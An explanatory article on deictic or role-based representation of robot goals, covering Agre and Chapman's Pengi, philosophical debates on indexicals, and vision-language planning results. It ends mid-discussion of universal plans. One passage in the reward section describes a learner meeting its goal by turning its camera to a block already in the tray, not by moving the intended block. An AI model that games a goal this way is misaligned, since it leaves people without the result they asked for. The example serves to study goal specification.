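# Deictic and indexical-functional representations for specifying robot goals

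## How a robot's goal refers to things in the world

A designer who wants a robot to move a block has to decide how the robot's goal will refer to that block. Deictic representation picks out objects by their relation to an agent and to what the agent is doing, as in "the block I'm pushing". Identity-based representation instead gives each object a lasting name, such as BLOCK-37, that doesn't depend on what the agent is doing. Researchers also call deictic representation indexical-functional, because it relates things to the agent (indexical) and to the agent's current projects (functional).

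Philip Agre and David Chapman brought the idea into artificial intelligence in the late 1980s with a game-playing program, which they described in *Pengi* as doing without explicit models of the world. Lee Spector's course notes, *Situated Activity*, contrast a stored fact giving the coordinates of block-213 with "the-block-I'm-pushing". Agre's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), draws the same contrast between CUP-37 and the-cup-I-am-drinking-from. Agre held that objective identity is "rarely a help, usually a hindrance" to an agent in the middle of an activity. The case for this strong claim starts from what a robot has to do to find out whether it has reached its goal.

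### Checking a goal

A goal is a condition on the world that some process must be able to check. The process may be the robot's own software, a simulator or a person watching, but without one the robot cannot determine when to stop. Each term in the goal therefore needs a link, called grounding, to something that sensors can register. A robot with the goal "the cup is empty" needs procedures for finding the cup in the camera image and determining whether it is empty.

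Classical planning, the branch of AI that computes a sequence of actions from a known starting situation to a goal, does not itself establish how the goal refers to things in the world. In the standard form described in *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025), a planning problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal state. The domain lists the available actions and the predicates, which are properties and relations such as "holding" or "on". The predicate holding(x) is true or false only once an object replaces x, as in holding(bowl). A state lists all the filled-in predicates that are true, and the planner treats any that are missing as false. In this notation, the goal On(BLOCK-37, BLOCK-4) is met only when one particular block rests on another particular block.

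The planner takes the state as given, whereas a robot starts with camera images. Merler and colleagues therefore obtained the state by putting yes-no questions to a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and answers in text. For holding(bowl) the question was "Is the agent holding a bowl?" They used further questions to check each action before and after the robot carried it out. Averaged over methods and five open-source models, this approach solved 46% of tasks in a simulated world of coloured blocks, against 9% when the model chose the actions itself. In a simulated household it solved only 5%, against 34%, even though the experimenters had already removed two difficulties. The simulator filled in facts outside the camera's view, and wherever a scene held several identical objects the experimenters drew labelled boxes around them ("book_1", "book_2"), since the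 model could not have told from the image which book was which.

A user can refer to a block by its colour instead of a name as long as every block is a different colour. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), another planning system that uses vision-language models, accepts goals such as "grey on blue". It first extracts the objects from the scene and then works out which predicates hold among them. If the scene had two grey blocks, "grey on blue" would no longer specify which one the user meant.

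A goal stated by role asks for different things. Take "the block I'm holding is on the block I'm looking at" and compare it with the planner's goal:

| | On(BLOCK-37, BLOCK-4) | "The block I'm holding is on the block I'm looking at" |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive now | Where both blocks are, and whether the first rests on the second | Whether the gripper has a block in it, what lies at the centre of the camera image, and whether the held block rests on that |
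| Remember | Which visible block is BLOCK-37 and which is BLOCK-4, for as long as the goal stands | Nothing about particular blocks |
| Recognise again | Each block, every time the robot has lost sight of it | Nothing, so long as a block fills each role |

In the right-hand column, the gripper and the camera help determine which object a goal refers to. Pressure sensors in the fingers detect a held block without identifying which block it is. However, when the robot opens its gripper to leave the block in place, it is no longer holding a block, so the condition becomes false just when a person would call the job done. The designer must either have the robot check the goal just before release or write "the block I was just holding", which reintroduces a little memory.

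Most of the difficulty is in the last row of the table. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, measured how well video models track an object among look-alikes. They made 100 synthetic videos of about 12 seconds, half with cups and half with playing cards, each showing three identical objects and five swaps. A model saw the target at the start and had to say where it ended up. Every existing model they tested scored near chance, which is one in three. Gemini-3-Pro, one of the strongest available at the time, scored 34%. Most of the models were almost perfect with no swaps, but accuracy dropped sharply with a single swap, and even with only two objects the models did no better than guessing. Appearance cues had hidden this weakness in an older test of filmed cup games, where Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% overall but only 31% on the clips with three identical opaque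 cups and at least one swap.

Liu and Lee also give a mathematical reason for the difference. If each object looks unique, the model can find the target by searching the last frame. If the objects look the same, it must work out how they moved between each pair of neighbouring frames and combine those rearrangements in order. Liu and Lee prove that this problem is NC¹-complete for five or more objects. If a widely held conjecture is true, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve such problems for videos of arbitrary length unless it writes out intermediate steps. A model they fine-tuned to write out the object's path before answering scored above 90%. Tracking look-alikes is therefore feasible, but it takes a method built for the purpose. These figures describe models from early 2026 or before.

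An agent that refers to objects by their roles has to maintain the link between each role and the object that currently fills it, which Agre calls a binding. He says that an agent maintains its binding for the-cup-I-am-drinking-from through habits, such as always setting the cup down on the same coaster. He adds that this can take any amount of work, as when a person who has bought a round at a bar has to keep track of whose glass is whose. If Monday's cup and Tuesday's cup have no salient differences, his agent cannot tell them apart, but this hardly matters for drinking tea.

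### Indexicals and action

The word "indexical" comes from the study of language, where it covers words such as "I", "here", "now" and "this", whose reference depends on who says them, when and where. In his 1979 article *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry argued that such words have a special connection with action. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper and stopped to look in his own cart. He had come to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I".

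A belief can be about the right person without leading to the right action. Perry imagines seeing himself in mirrors at the ends of the aisle without recognising himself, pointing, and saying truly "he is making a mess". The belief is about Perry, yet it would make him push his cart faster. In another of his examples, a professor has known all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up only on realising that it starts now. In a third, a lost hiker who wrote the area's guidebook knows every trail, but stands still until he comes to believe "this is the Mt. Tallac trail". A robot with a complete map of named blocks is in the hiker's position until something connects the names with what its camera shows.

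Perry's solution separates the state a believer is in from what the believer believes. All the shoppers who would say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, which leads each of them to look in his or her own cart, but what they believe differs from person to person. Someone can also believe the same thing while in different states. The professor believes the same thing of noon all day, first as "the meeting will begin", then as "the meeting is beginning", and those states call for different actions. Similarly to the shoppers' shared state, a rule that starts from "the block I'm holding" works unchanged for whatever block the robot has picked up.

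In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990, later expanded), Ruth Millikan accepts that some thoughts are essential to action but denies that they are indexical. She argues that their function sets them apart. If a postcard from Barcelona reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome", the reader knows that "I" stands for whoever wrote the card and that the card is in his hand, but neither fact helps him work out how to reach the writer. To understand an indexical, a reader must already have some other way of identifying the thing it stands for. Unlike the word "I", a person's inner term for herself always stands for the same person, so its reference doesn't depend on context. It works more like a private name with an unusual connection to her abilities to move. Millikan also doubts that most thoughts leading to action mention the self at all. A bee's dance shows the direction of nectar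 relative to the hive and the sun, though no part of the dance stands for either.

Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, replied that critics, including Millikan, had misread him, and that he had never claimed that a mind contains an inner indexical word. An animal's perceptions carry information about its current surroundings, and no special symbol needs to mark this. Perry and Millikan are therefore close on the point that matters for robots, and Agre is close to both. He calls phrases like the-cup-I-am-drinking-from "theorist's conveniences", names that the researcher uses for what the agent's machinery does.

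In *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical*, Paul Teller tries to do without indexicals altogether. He imagines robots of different colours on a grid surrounded by mirrors, with a message board that shows orders such as "Red-robot: move to B5". Each robot has a register containing the name of its own colour and obeys an order if the colours match. In a second version, the robots have no register. Instead, a robot stamps its feet, looks in the mirrors to see what colour the stamping robot is, and compares that colour with the order. Each robot uses only third-person descriptions to find out which orders apply to it.

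The example refutes the claim that acting is impossible without indexical symbols. However, it depends on wiring that connects each robot's eyes to its own feet, as Teller says, and on no two robots sharing a colour. If someone painted a second robot red and updated its register, both robots would set off for B5. Third-person reference would fail because the description would no longer pick out a single robot, the same problem that led the experimenters to draw boxes around identical books.

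Haythem Ismail, in *Now*, takes a middle position for artificial agents. He treats "I" as a constant because its reference never changes within one agent's private language. The reference of "now" does change, and he handles it in a lower layer that deals with perception and movement, while the symbols used for reasoning stay free of indexicals. Symbols for visible objects are grounded by aligning them with detailed perceptual records in that lower layer, and a robot may be able to distinguish two objects in those records even when it cannot distinguish them in its reasoning. For a designer, the grammar of a goal therefore matters less than which signals from the camera and gripper determine the object that a term stands for, and at what time.

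### Two identical blocks

Timing matters because a goal stated by role has two possible readings. Perry (1997), in *Indexicals and Demonstratives*, draws a similar distinction. "Jim was born in Lincoln" is about Jim, whatever job he has, whereas "The manager of Kinko's was born in Lincoln" would be true if anyone born in Lincoln held the post. Indexicals are a mixed case in his account because a condition, such as being the person who is speaking, determines the object, but the sentence is about the object and not the condition.

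A goal that refers to an object by its role can be read as object-fixed or role-following. On the object-fixed reading, the goal stays with whichever object filled the role when someone set the goal. On the role-following reading, the goal concerns whichever object fills the role at each moment, so its object can change. People usually understand "put this block in the tray" in the object-fixed way. For a robot clearing a table, "the block nearest to me is in the tray" makes more sense as role-following, because each time one block goes in, the next one takes over the role.

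Suppose a robot faces two identical grey blocks, BLOCK-37 on the left of a table and BLOCK-38 on the right, with an empty tray behind them. Its camera points at the left-hand block. One designer gives it the goal In(BLOCK-37, TRAY). Another gives it the goal "the block I'm looking at is in the tray". While the arm is reaching out, someone swaps the blocks. What counts as success depends on how things end:

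| How the episode ends | In(BLOCK-37, TRAY) | Role-based goal, object-fixed | Role-based goal, role-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera stayed on the left-hand spot; BLOCK-38 is in the tray and the robot is looking at it | Failure | Failure | Success |
| The camera followed BLOCK-37 through the swap; BLOCK-37 is in the tray and the robot is looking at it | Success | Success | Success |
| BLOCK-37 is in the tray, but the robot is looking at BLOCK-38 on the table | Success | Success | Failure |

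The first two columns of results agree only because the robot was looking at BLOCK-37 when it received the goal. If the camera had pointed to the right, the object-fixed goal would have referred to BLOCK-38. The name BLOCK-37 should also still refer to the same block tomorrow, whereas an object-fixed goal has to stay linked to its block only until the task is over.

If the camera missed the swap, the robot cannot check either of them from a later image, although there is still a fact about which block is which. The role-following goal has the advantage that the robot can check it by looking at what is in front of it, but the robot may then accept a block that the person did not mean.

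### Goals as rewards

Many later systems learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, and the choice of reading also affects what behaviour they learn.

A state is a description of the world at one moment. In the block example, it could include the positions of the two blocks, the arm and the tray, and the direction of the camera. The robot's internal state, which is the information its perception passes to the part that makes decisions, may contain much less. If the internal state leaves out something that matters, different situations can look the same to the robot. This problem is called perceptual aliasing.

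A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns an action to each state or, more generally, a probability π(a | s) to each action a in state s. Learning means improving the policy.

Designers usually tell a learner what the goal is through a reward, a number the learner receives after each action. For a goal with a clear end, the reward can be 1 when the goal condition becomes true and 0 at every other step. Some process has to compute that number, so the reward needs grounding just as a planner's goal does.

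A Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives after n steps is multiplied by γⁿ. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Under the Markov property, the probability of the next state and reward given the current state sₜ and action aₜ is the same as their probability given the entire history s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ. An object-fixed goal can violate this property. After the swap, two histories may lead to the same arrangement of blocks, arm and camera, but the goal may refer to BLOCK-37 in one and BLOCK-38 in the other, depending on where the camera pointed at the start. The same action would then earn a reward in only one case. Adding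 the original binding to the state restores the property.

A role-following goal needs no such addition, but the robot can satisfy it by changing which object it refers to. Suppose BLOCK-38 is already in the tray, BLOCK-37 is on the table, and the robot is looking at BLOCK-37 when it receives the goal "the block I'm looking at is in the tray". The robot could carry BLOCK-37 to the tray. It could also make the goal true without moving either block, by turning its camera to BLOCK-38. If carrying takes eight steps, turning the camera takes one, and γ is 0.9, then carrying is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and turning the camera is worth 0.9. A learner that maximises its reward will turn the camera. The robot is working correctly, because looking is one of its actions and the designer has let that action determine which block the goal refers to.

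One remedy is to fix the referent when the goal arrives. The system attaches a marker to the block the camera is pointing at and judges the goal by that block from then on, wherever the camera turns. This object-fixed reading requires the tracking that Liu and Lee's models could not do unaided. *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026) separates identification from tracking, which suits this reading. In one of its card games, a vision-language model identifies the queen once, from a 1.3-second clip in which the card lies face up, and a separate tracker running at 30 frames a second carries the card's identity through the shuffle. If the marker slips to the neighbouring block during a swap, the robot will put the wrong block in the tray, and a check that relies on the same marker will report success.

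The other remedy is to judge success by the state of the world instead of the marker. A fixed camera above the table, or the simulator during training, could trigger the reward when the number of blocks in the tray rises from one to two. The robot can't change that number with its own camera, and counting doesn't require telling the blocks apart. But the count doesn't show whether the robot moved the block the person meant. If that matters, the reward system has to track the two identical blocks itself.

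## Pengi and representation by role, 1986–1988

Pengi is a program that plays the video game Pengo. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote it at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, with Chapman doing most of the programming. In a 1986 paper, since republished on Chapman's website Meaningness, they had argued that abstract reasoning grows out of concrete activity, so research should begin with concrete activity. They could apply this argument by building Pengi. In *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman told Marick that philosophers had long held similar ideas and that the new part was writing code.

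### Pengo and the planner's way of playing it

In Pengo, the player uses a joystick and a button to steer a penguin through a maze of ice cubes. Bees chase the penguin and sting it to death if they get close enough. Both the bees and the penguin can kick an ice cube, which slides in the direction of the kick and kills any bee or penguin it hits. The player wins by killing all the bees. The bees move at the penguin's speed, mostly towards it, and change direction at random every few seconds. They kick a cube at the penguin whenever they happen to be in the right place, but they don't manoeuvre to get there.

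Classical planning dominated AI at the time. A planner for Pengo would need a world model, a store of statements about everything on the board, in which each bee and ice cube had its own name, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61. A separate process would update the statements as things moved, and an executive would carry out the planned moves. Agre traces this approach to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by Miller, Galanter and Pribram that treats a plan as essentially a computer program.

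Such plans often fail in Pengo. While the penguin is walking round a cube to kick it at a bee, the bee may fly off, another bee may come into range, or a bee may kick the cube away. An executive can check that each step is still possible before taking it, but this check doesn't detect when a different plan has become better.

Agre also objects to the names themselves. In many planning programs the simulated world and the planner's model share the same symbols, so the designer can treat MOVE(BLOCK-A, BLOCK-B) as a basic action without explaining how a hand would find BLOCK-A. In a real kitchen the agent has to do that work, and Agre thinks much of it is wasted. If a housemate finishes the corn flakes at night and opens a new box, an agent that uses lasting names has to work out that this morning's box is CFB-137 and not CFB-136. It also needs a symbol for every screw it takes out of a box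 and every coathanger in the wardrobe. Agre judges this way of describing the world by whether it is useful, and he doesn't deny that objects exist independently of any observer.

### Entities and aspects

Agre's alternative describes the board through the parts that things play in the penguin's current activity. An entity is a role that something in the world can fill for the agent, and an aspect is a condition on one or more entities that the agent can register. Agre writes entities as hyphenated noun phrases and aspects as hyphenated sentences. Pengi's entities include:

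- the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking
- the-bee-I-am-attacking
- the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-ice-cube-next-to-me
- the-direction-I-am-headed-in, which can be up, down, left or right and so isn't an object at all

The "I" in these names stands for the penguin that the program controls. One aspect is the-bee-I-am-attacking-is-running-away-from-me. Spector's notes give the names "the-block-I'm-pushing", where the block is an ice cube, and "the-corridor-I'm-running-along". The differences in wording don't affect the program, since the names are only labels for human readers.

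In an interview, Chapman told Marick that the Pengi paper had used "indexical-functional", which he found a mouthful, and that he later suggested the shorter "deictic", a word from linguistics. He also said that "representation" was misleading. He described aspects as affordances, which are features of a situation that a creature can perceive and that offer it a way to act.

Suppose the penguin, an ice cube and a bee are in a straight line with the cube in the middle. Whichever of the penguin and the bee is closer to the cube can reach it first and kick it at the other. If the bee is closer, the penguin has to get out of the way, though the danger is less urgent if the bee is moving away from the cube. If the penguin is closer, it should run for the cube. A single aspect, which of them is closer to the cube, determines whether the bee is a threat or a target, and Pengi can make all of these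 distinctions without determining which bee it is.

### Markers, operators and gates

Pengi has a visual system, a central system that selects actions, and a very simple motor system. The central system gets information about the image only by sending requests to the visual system, which returns short answers, most of them a single yes-or-no bit.

The visual system has six markers, movable pointers that the central system can place on objects in the image. A marker on a moving object moves with it. About twenty visual operators place markers, inspect what is under them and compare their positions. These are some of them:

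| Operator | Effect |
|---|---|
| index-moving-thing-near!(m, n, r) | Puts marker m on a moving object within distance r of marker n |
| warp-marker!(m, n) | Puts marker m where marker n is, and makes it follow the same object |
| warp-freespace! | Sends a marker across empty space in a given direction and puts it on the first object in the way |
| marks-bee?(m) | Reports whether marker m is on a bee |
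| nearer?(n, p, q) | Compares the distance from n to p with the distance from n to q |
| freespace-between?(m, n) | Reports whether there is only empty space between two marked objects |

The operators come largely from Shimon Ullman's theory of visual routines (1984), which holds that people work out spatial relations in a scene by combining a small set of basic operations, such as marking a place or colouring in a region. Ullman thought of a routine as something like a computer program, which the mind either assembles when needed or retrieves from a library. Pengi contains no such programs, and Agre uses "visual routine" only to name a recurring pattern of requests and answers between the two systems. Dana Ballard and others later studied how people use their gaze as a kind of pointer.

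The central system consists of several hundred AND, OR and NOT gates. Its output depends only on its present input, so it has no stored program and cannot record its current goal. On each clock tick, the gates turn the visual system's answers into a three-bit motor command and the next set of visual requests. Delay lines hold each answer for one extra tick so that the circuit can match the latest answer to the request that produced it.

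Anything that has to last longer depends on the markers' positions. At the start of a game, marker 0 isn't on the penguin, so a gate requests an operator that puts it there. From the next tick on, the test "is marker 0 on a penguin?" is true, which switches off the request for the rest of the game. The marker follows the penguin, so the binding holds without the central system storing anything.

Agre found sharing the operators the hardest part of the design. Pengi might need the same operator in a single tick to check whether a bee is close to one cube and whether the penguin is close to another. The designers gave some uses priority over others, and where this became too complicated, they built a second copy of the operator.

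### From markers to a kick

Pengi's longest entity name is the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with. Pengi finds this cube in a few steps, without interpreting the name as a description. Suppose the penguin has just kicked a cube to the right.

1. One marker is already on the kicked cube and moves along with it.
2. The central system has the direction of the kick, which is to the right.
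3. It requests an operator that starts at this marker, travels right across the empty space and drops a second marker on the first thing it meets.
4. The second marker now picks out the cube in the long name, and other operators can test it, for example for whether it is in line with a bee.

Pengi's usual way of killing a bee uses four markers. Marker 0 stays on the penguin, and marker 1 is on the current bee, the one Pengi is attacking or avoiding. Marker 2 visits moving objects near the penguin. It moves to a new object every other tick, which leaves the tick in between for testing the object. If the object is a bee that is definitely closer to the penguin than the current one, marker 1 moves to it. Meanwhile, marker 3 visits the ice cubes near the penguin to find one to kick.

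In the simplified code that Agre prints, a cube is suitable when this condition is true:

F ∧ ¬M ∧ ¬(N ∧ T ∧ ¬A)

F means there is free space between the cube and the bee, and M means the cube is already moving. N means the bee may be nearer to the cube than the penguin is, T means the bee is heading towards the cube, and A means the penguin is already in line with the cube. The last part of the condition rules out cubes that the bee is likely to reach first, unless the penguin is already in line with them.

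Three rules then govern the attack. If the penguin isn't in line with the cube, it moves into line. If it is in line, it moves towards the cube. If it is next to the cube, it kicks the cube. Each rule depends only on the visual system's current output, and the steps happen in the right order because of the board's layout. If the bee flies out of range, the conditions become false and the attack stops, with no plan for Pengi to cancel. If the bee comes back, the attack can resume.

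The penguin uses the two-ice-cube trick when a bee isn't in line with any cube. It kicks one cube into a second, stationary cube, which stops the first in line with the bee. The penguin then walks round behind the first cube and kicks it at the bee. Agre says that a player can't win without doing this regularly.

A planner would deduce from its model that the first cube will stop in the right place, then make the second kick because it is the next step in the plan. Pengi instead uses its visual operators to check on the current board that both paths are clear and that the second cube is in position to stop the first. Once the first kick has worked, a cube is in line with a bee, and the rules for an ordinary attack apply, just as they would if the cube had been there since the start of the game.

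Pengi can therefore recover if the situation changes halfway through. If a bee kicks the stopping cube away before the first cube arrives, Pengi has no second step waiting to be carried out. If another bee becomes more urgent, Pengi deals with it and may complete the trick later. The first kick achieves nothing by itself, and Pengi makes it only because the designers knew what it would lead to and built a circuit for that case. Agre says they had foreseen the routine. When critics suggested that the network of gates was itself a plan, he replied that anyone could call it one by stretching the word until it was almost useless. He is right if a plan is a list of steps, but the network still contains the results of its designers' planning.

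### Where the goal is

A planner playing Pengo would have an explicit goal, such as "no bee is alive", which a programmer could replace with another. Nothing in the circuitry that Agre describes states that the aim is to kill the bees. The goal is implicit in several of the designers' decisions. They chose the-bee-I-am-attacking as an entity, decided what makes one bee more interesting than another, wrote the conditions for moving and kicking, and set which rule takes priority when two conflict. A different set of rules on the same visual system could produce a penguin that only runs away.

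Pengi's perception is closely tied to its purpose. The designers built an operator request that connects the entity the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking to the image, and they built it because kicking cubes wins games. Pengi never has to match a goal stated in one vocabulary with a scene described in another.

Pengi's design prevents anyone from giving it a new goal while it is running. If a person watching the game wanted it to spare one bee, or to keep the penguin in the left-hand corner, the designers would have to add gates. Agre expected that a harder game might require Pengi to refer occasionally to a plan, perhaps written in something like natural language, and use it as advice. Sonja, the system in Chapman (1990), takes instructions from a person.

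Pengi persists with an attack to some extent, which Agre compares to inertia. Its circuits stay occupied with a bee and a cube because its markers are already on them. When a lot is happening at once, Pengi may not have enough ticks to look around with marker 2, and another bee can come up behind the penguin and sting it. Agre says he often loses this way himself.

### Treating all bees alike

Suppose Pengi attacks BEE-34 now and BEE-35 a minute later. A program with lasting names can use the same knowledge in both cases only if it states that knowledge with variables, as in "for any bee x and any cube y, if y is between the penguin and x, then kick y". Before acting, the program has to find names to put in place of x and y. A pattern matcher does this by searching the world model for combinations that satisfy the rule. With 5 bees and 40 cubes, a rule about one bee and one cube has 200 possible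 combinations. A rule for the two-ice-cube trick, with a bee and two different cubes in order, has 5 × 40 × 39 = 7,800. A good matcher doesn't have to test each one separately, but it is a substantial mechanism and needs an accurate model.

Pengi doesn't need a matcher because its central system never receives information that distinguishes the two bees. The wire for "the bee I'm attacking is running away" carries the same bit whichever bee is under marker 1, and the rule attached to that wire works for both. Agre calls this passive transfer because Pengi never has to generalize a lesson about one bee before applying it to another.

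Pengi still has to search, but it does so in the image, by moving marker 3 through the nearby cubes one by one. The operator that moves the marker may not pick the nearest or best cube next. Agre guarantees only that it will reach each one eventually. He suggests that a fixed rotation would improve Pengi's play, since Pengi would notice newly dangerous bees and cubes sooner. With the simpler circuitry, Pengi therefore loses some time and can miss things.

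When critics objected that entities and markers are really variables, Agre answered that a variable connects two abstractions inside a machine, the variable and its current value, whereas a marker connects an agent with a thing in the world. Agre is right that they differ in where the connection is made. A marker picks out its object in the image, so Pengi doesn't need a separate process to match a name to what it sees. But a marker also behaves like a variable in some respects. Operators take a marker's number as an argument, and the object it stands for can change from one tick to the next. Much of the saving comes from having only six markers, most with a fixed job in the circuit.

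### Keeping hold of the cup

Agre insists that the names of his entities are not descriptions, although they look like them. A description such as "the cup I am drinking from" either applies to a cup or doesn't, and it doesn't specify how an agent could find that cup. Agre cares about the causal relationship that the agent maintains with the cup through habits such as setting it down on the same coaster. These habits don't define the cup, because he says he could still have recognised it by its colour and shape if someone had moved it.

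Pengi works similarly. A bee is the-bee-I-am-attacking because marker 1 is following it and the circuits for moving and kicking use marker 1. If the marker ended up on a different bee, Pengi would attack that one. Agre rejects for the same reason the suggestion that a logical language with an added symbol "I" could express everything his scheme does. Such a language could express the relation between the agent and the cup, but it would leave out how the agent keeps track of the cup.

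In *Representation and indexicality*, Agre (1997) still proposed that the most basic forms of representation are parts of patterns of interaction that extend over time. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) developed formal tools for describing how the conventions an agent maintains make its tasks simpler to compute. The coaster habit is such a convention, since it lets the agent find the cup by looking in one spot.

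Pengi maintains the-bee-I-am-attacking in a way that mixes the two readings of a role-based goal, object-fixed and role-following. While marker 1 follows a bee, Pengi stays with that bee through every change of direction, as an object-fixed goal would require. When a more interesting bee appears, the marker jumps to it and Pengi attacks that bee instead, which fits the role-following reading. This is sensible in Pengo because the player has to kill all the bees anyway, but the same rule would be a fault in a robot asked to fetch one particular cup.

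### One object with two roles

Agre reports two cases where describing things by role led a person into a mistake. In one, he was reading a newspaper at an outdoor café and put his coffee mug on it to keep the breeze from carrying it off. When he later lifted the mug to drink, the newspaper started to blow away. The mug had two roles, the cup he was drinking from and the paperweight, and lifting it to drink stopped it from serving as the paperweight.

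If an agent had recorded under one name, such as MUG-12, that an object was both its cup and its paperweight, it could have checked those records before acting and found that it was about to lift its paperweight. Agre's remedy is to add another aspect, the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-the-same-as-the-paperweight-holding-down-my-papers. This brings identity back into the scheme as a relation between two roles, and an agent needs it only for pairs of roles that are likely to interfere with each other. It is hard to know in advance which pairs those are, since an agent with n roles has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Agre suggests that a person starts to register such an aspect after making a mistake like this one. Pengi can't learn, so its designers would have had to anticipate the problem.

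The other case concerns a friend who was working 120 hours a week at a software company with the help of cocaine. The drug dried out his nose, so he went to the office water cooler for drops of water to relieve it, as well as to drink. After someone moved the cooler, he remembered the new spot whenever he was thirsty, but for a couple of weeks he kept going to the old spot when his nose was dry.

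The mug case involves conflicting actions, whereas here the man failed to apply what he had learned about the cooler in one role when it played the other. If he had stored the new location under a single name for the cooler, both habits could have used it. Passive transfer lets a rule learned about one bee apply to the next bee in the same role, but it doesn't transfer knowledge about a single object between its different roles. The story comes from one person's memory of a friend and can't show how often people make such errors, but a system designed as Agre describes would make them too.

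Each role also has only one filler at a time. Agre defends this restriction by pointing out that an agent with a body can drink from only one cup and face in only one direction at once. If it has to deal with several similar objects, he argues, it must take them in turn. Pengi therefore has only one current bee, even when two are approaching from opposite sides. It can find the second bee using marker 2, but the circuits that plan the penguin's escape or attack use the bee under marker 1. Agre calls this a strong claim. It is easier to accept for cups than for a goal such as "put all the red blocks in the tray", which concerns a whole group of objects. The agent can reach that goal only by filling the same role repeatedly and having some way to determine when no candidates are left.

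### The dangerous bee

Critics argued that if Pengi had to keep track of one especially dangerous bee, it would need a name for that bee.

Agre answers that naming an object is easy, but that the name doesn't help anyone follow the bee. He invites readers to choose a monster in a video game and try to keep track of it while playing, which he says is "next to impossible". In his view this is rarely a problem, because things that look the same are usually interchangeable. When an object matters in some way that isn't obvious, people mark it or put it in a special place. He accepts that proper names are sometimes useful, but regards them as a complicated part of natural language rather than a basic element of representation.

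He is right that a name alone is no evidence of which bee is which after two look-alikes have crossed paths. But his remedies don't work in this game. The penguin can't paint a bee, and elsewhere in the thesis Agre himself lists keeping things in a special place among the techniques a Pengo player can't rely on, since the bees keep moving at random.

He also seems to make tracking sound harder than it is, at least over short periods. Chapman told Marick that psychological experiments of the time had suggested people could follow perhaps six objects at once, which is why the visual system had a small fixed number of markers. Pengi's markers follow moving bees, so it already has what it needs to keep track of one.

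Suppose bee A is much more dangerous than bee B, though they look the same. Marker 1 stays on A as long as A is the closest threat. When B gets closer to the penguin than A, marker 1 moves to B. The delay lines hold the previous answers for one more tick, and after that Pengi has no record of having singled out A. When marker 2 later lands on A, the visual system reports a bee, just as it would for B. The objection therefore holds against Pengi as its designers built it.

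They could have repaired this by reserving a fifth marker for A, with a rule that it must never move to another bee. Pengi would then have an entity like the-bee-I-have-to-watch. It would still have no lasting name for A, but the marker would serve much the same purpose until the end of the game. But a second dangerous bee would need another marker, and Pengi has only six, whereas a program can add as many names as it needs. Pengi would also need a way to establish that A is dangerous. If a single glance at A's movement is enough, a gate can detect it. If the danger shows only in A's behaviour over several seconds, the central system can't gather the evidence, because its memory lasts only one tick. And if tracking failed even briefly, Pengi couldn't use the marker to find A again among the other bees.

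### What Pengi's play can establish

Several features of Pengo make the approach easier. The whole board is always visible and, as Agre admits, nothing is ever behind Pengi. A marker can therefore stay on a bee for the entire game, while a robot that turns round loses sight of its cup. The board also contains only three kinds of object, which look very different from each other, and almost all of the objects are ice cubes, which stay put unless something kicks them. Every bee follows the same simple rules, so in the ordinary game no bee is inherently more dangerous than another.

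The vision is simulated as well. The designers lacked software that could pick the objects out of a picture, so the operators read the game program's internal data. The central system still receives only bits, never the game's labels for the bees. However, a simulated marker can follow a bee without confusing it with a neighbour, because the game already keeps them apart. Agre had criticised other researchers for letting a planner share its symbols with a simulated world. Pengi avoids that fault, but it doesn't test whether a camera and real image processing could keep the markers in the right place, which his account of entities depends on.

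People also chose all the entities and wired all the rules. Agre says that this was hard only because the details of the game were hard to understand, and he leaves open how a learning system would find good entities. He adds that Pengi couldn't form the new representations it would need if the bees changed their behaviour substantially.

Agre writes that Pengi played a little better than he did, won "from time to time" and usually put up a good fight. Chapman, an expert player, did things that neither of them could describe well enough to build into the program. His brief account gives no win rate and no result for a planner playing the same game. Agre treats Pengi as an illustration of what he had concluded from observing everyday activities such as making breakfast, and doesn't claim that it proves anything about them. Matthew Ginsberg later included Pengi in a critique of systems that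 act without planning, and Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake*.

Pengi's occasional wins show that a circuit without names or stored plans can play a fast game with some success, but not how much of that success comes from representing things by role. Pengi also reconsiders its action on every tick, uses tactics that a skilled player helped write, and receives error-free answers from its visual system. A program with a name for every bee could have had all these advantages too, if its computer was fast enough to keep the world model up to date.

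## Giving such a system a goal from outside, 1989–1995

Anyone who wanted Pengi to do something other than kill bees had to add gates to its circuit. Over the next few years, researchers tried several ways of stating a goal to a system that represents things by role. Chapman wrote a program that takes its goal from a stack of blocks on the table, to answer an argument that systems like Pengi could never deal with problems of an interesting size. He wrote another that takes instructions while it plays a video game. Bradley Rhodes, at the MIT Media Lab, gave an agent a slot for the object that currently matters. Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque worked out a logic in which a robot's plan can contain the term "now".

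### Ginsberg's count

The argument is about universal plans, which Marcel Schoppers proposed. A universal plan works like a large table. The agent reads its sensors, looks up its situation and takes the action listed there. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg defines a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions, which the agent can carry out immediately. He classes Pengi as an approximate universal plan because Pengi's circuit sometimes produces an action unrelated to its goals.

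Suppose an agent has n binary sensors and every combination of readings can occur, giving 2ⁿ situations. If the agent can switch each of a actions on or off, it has 2ᵃ possible responses to each situation, so there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) different universal plans.

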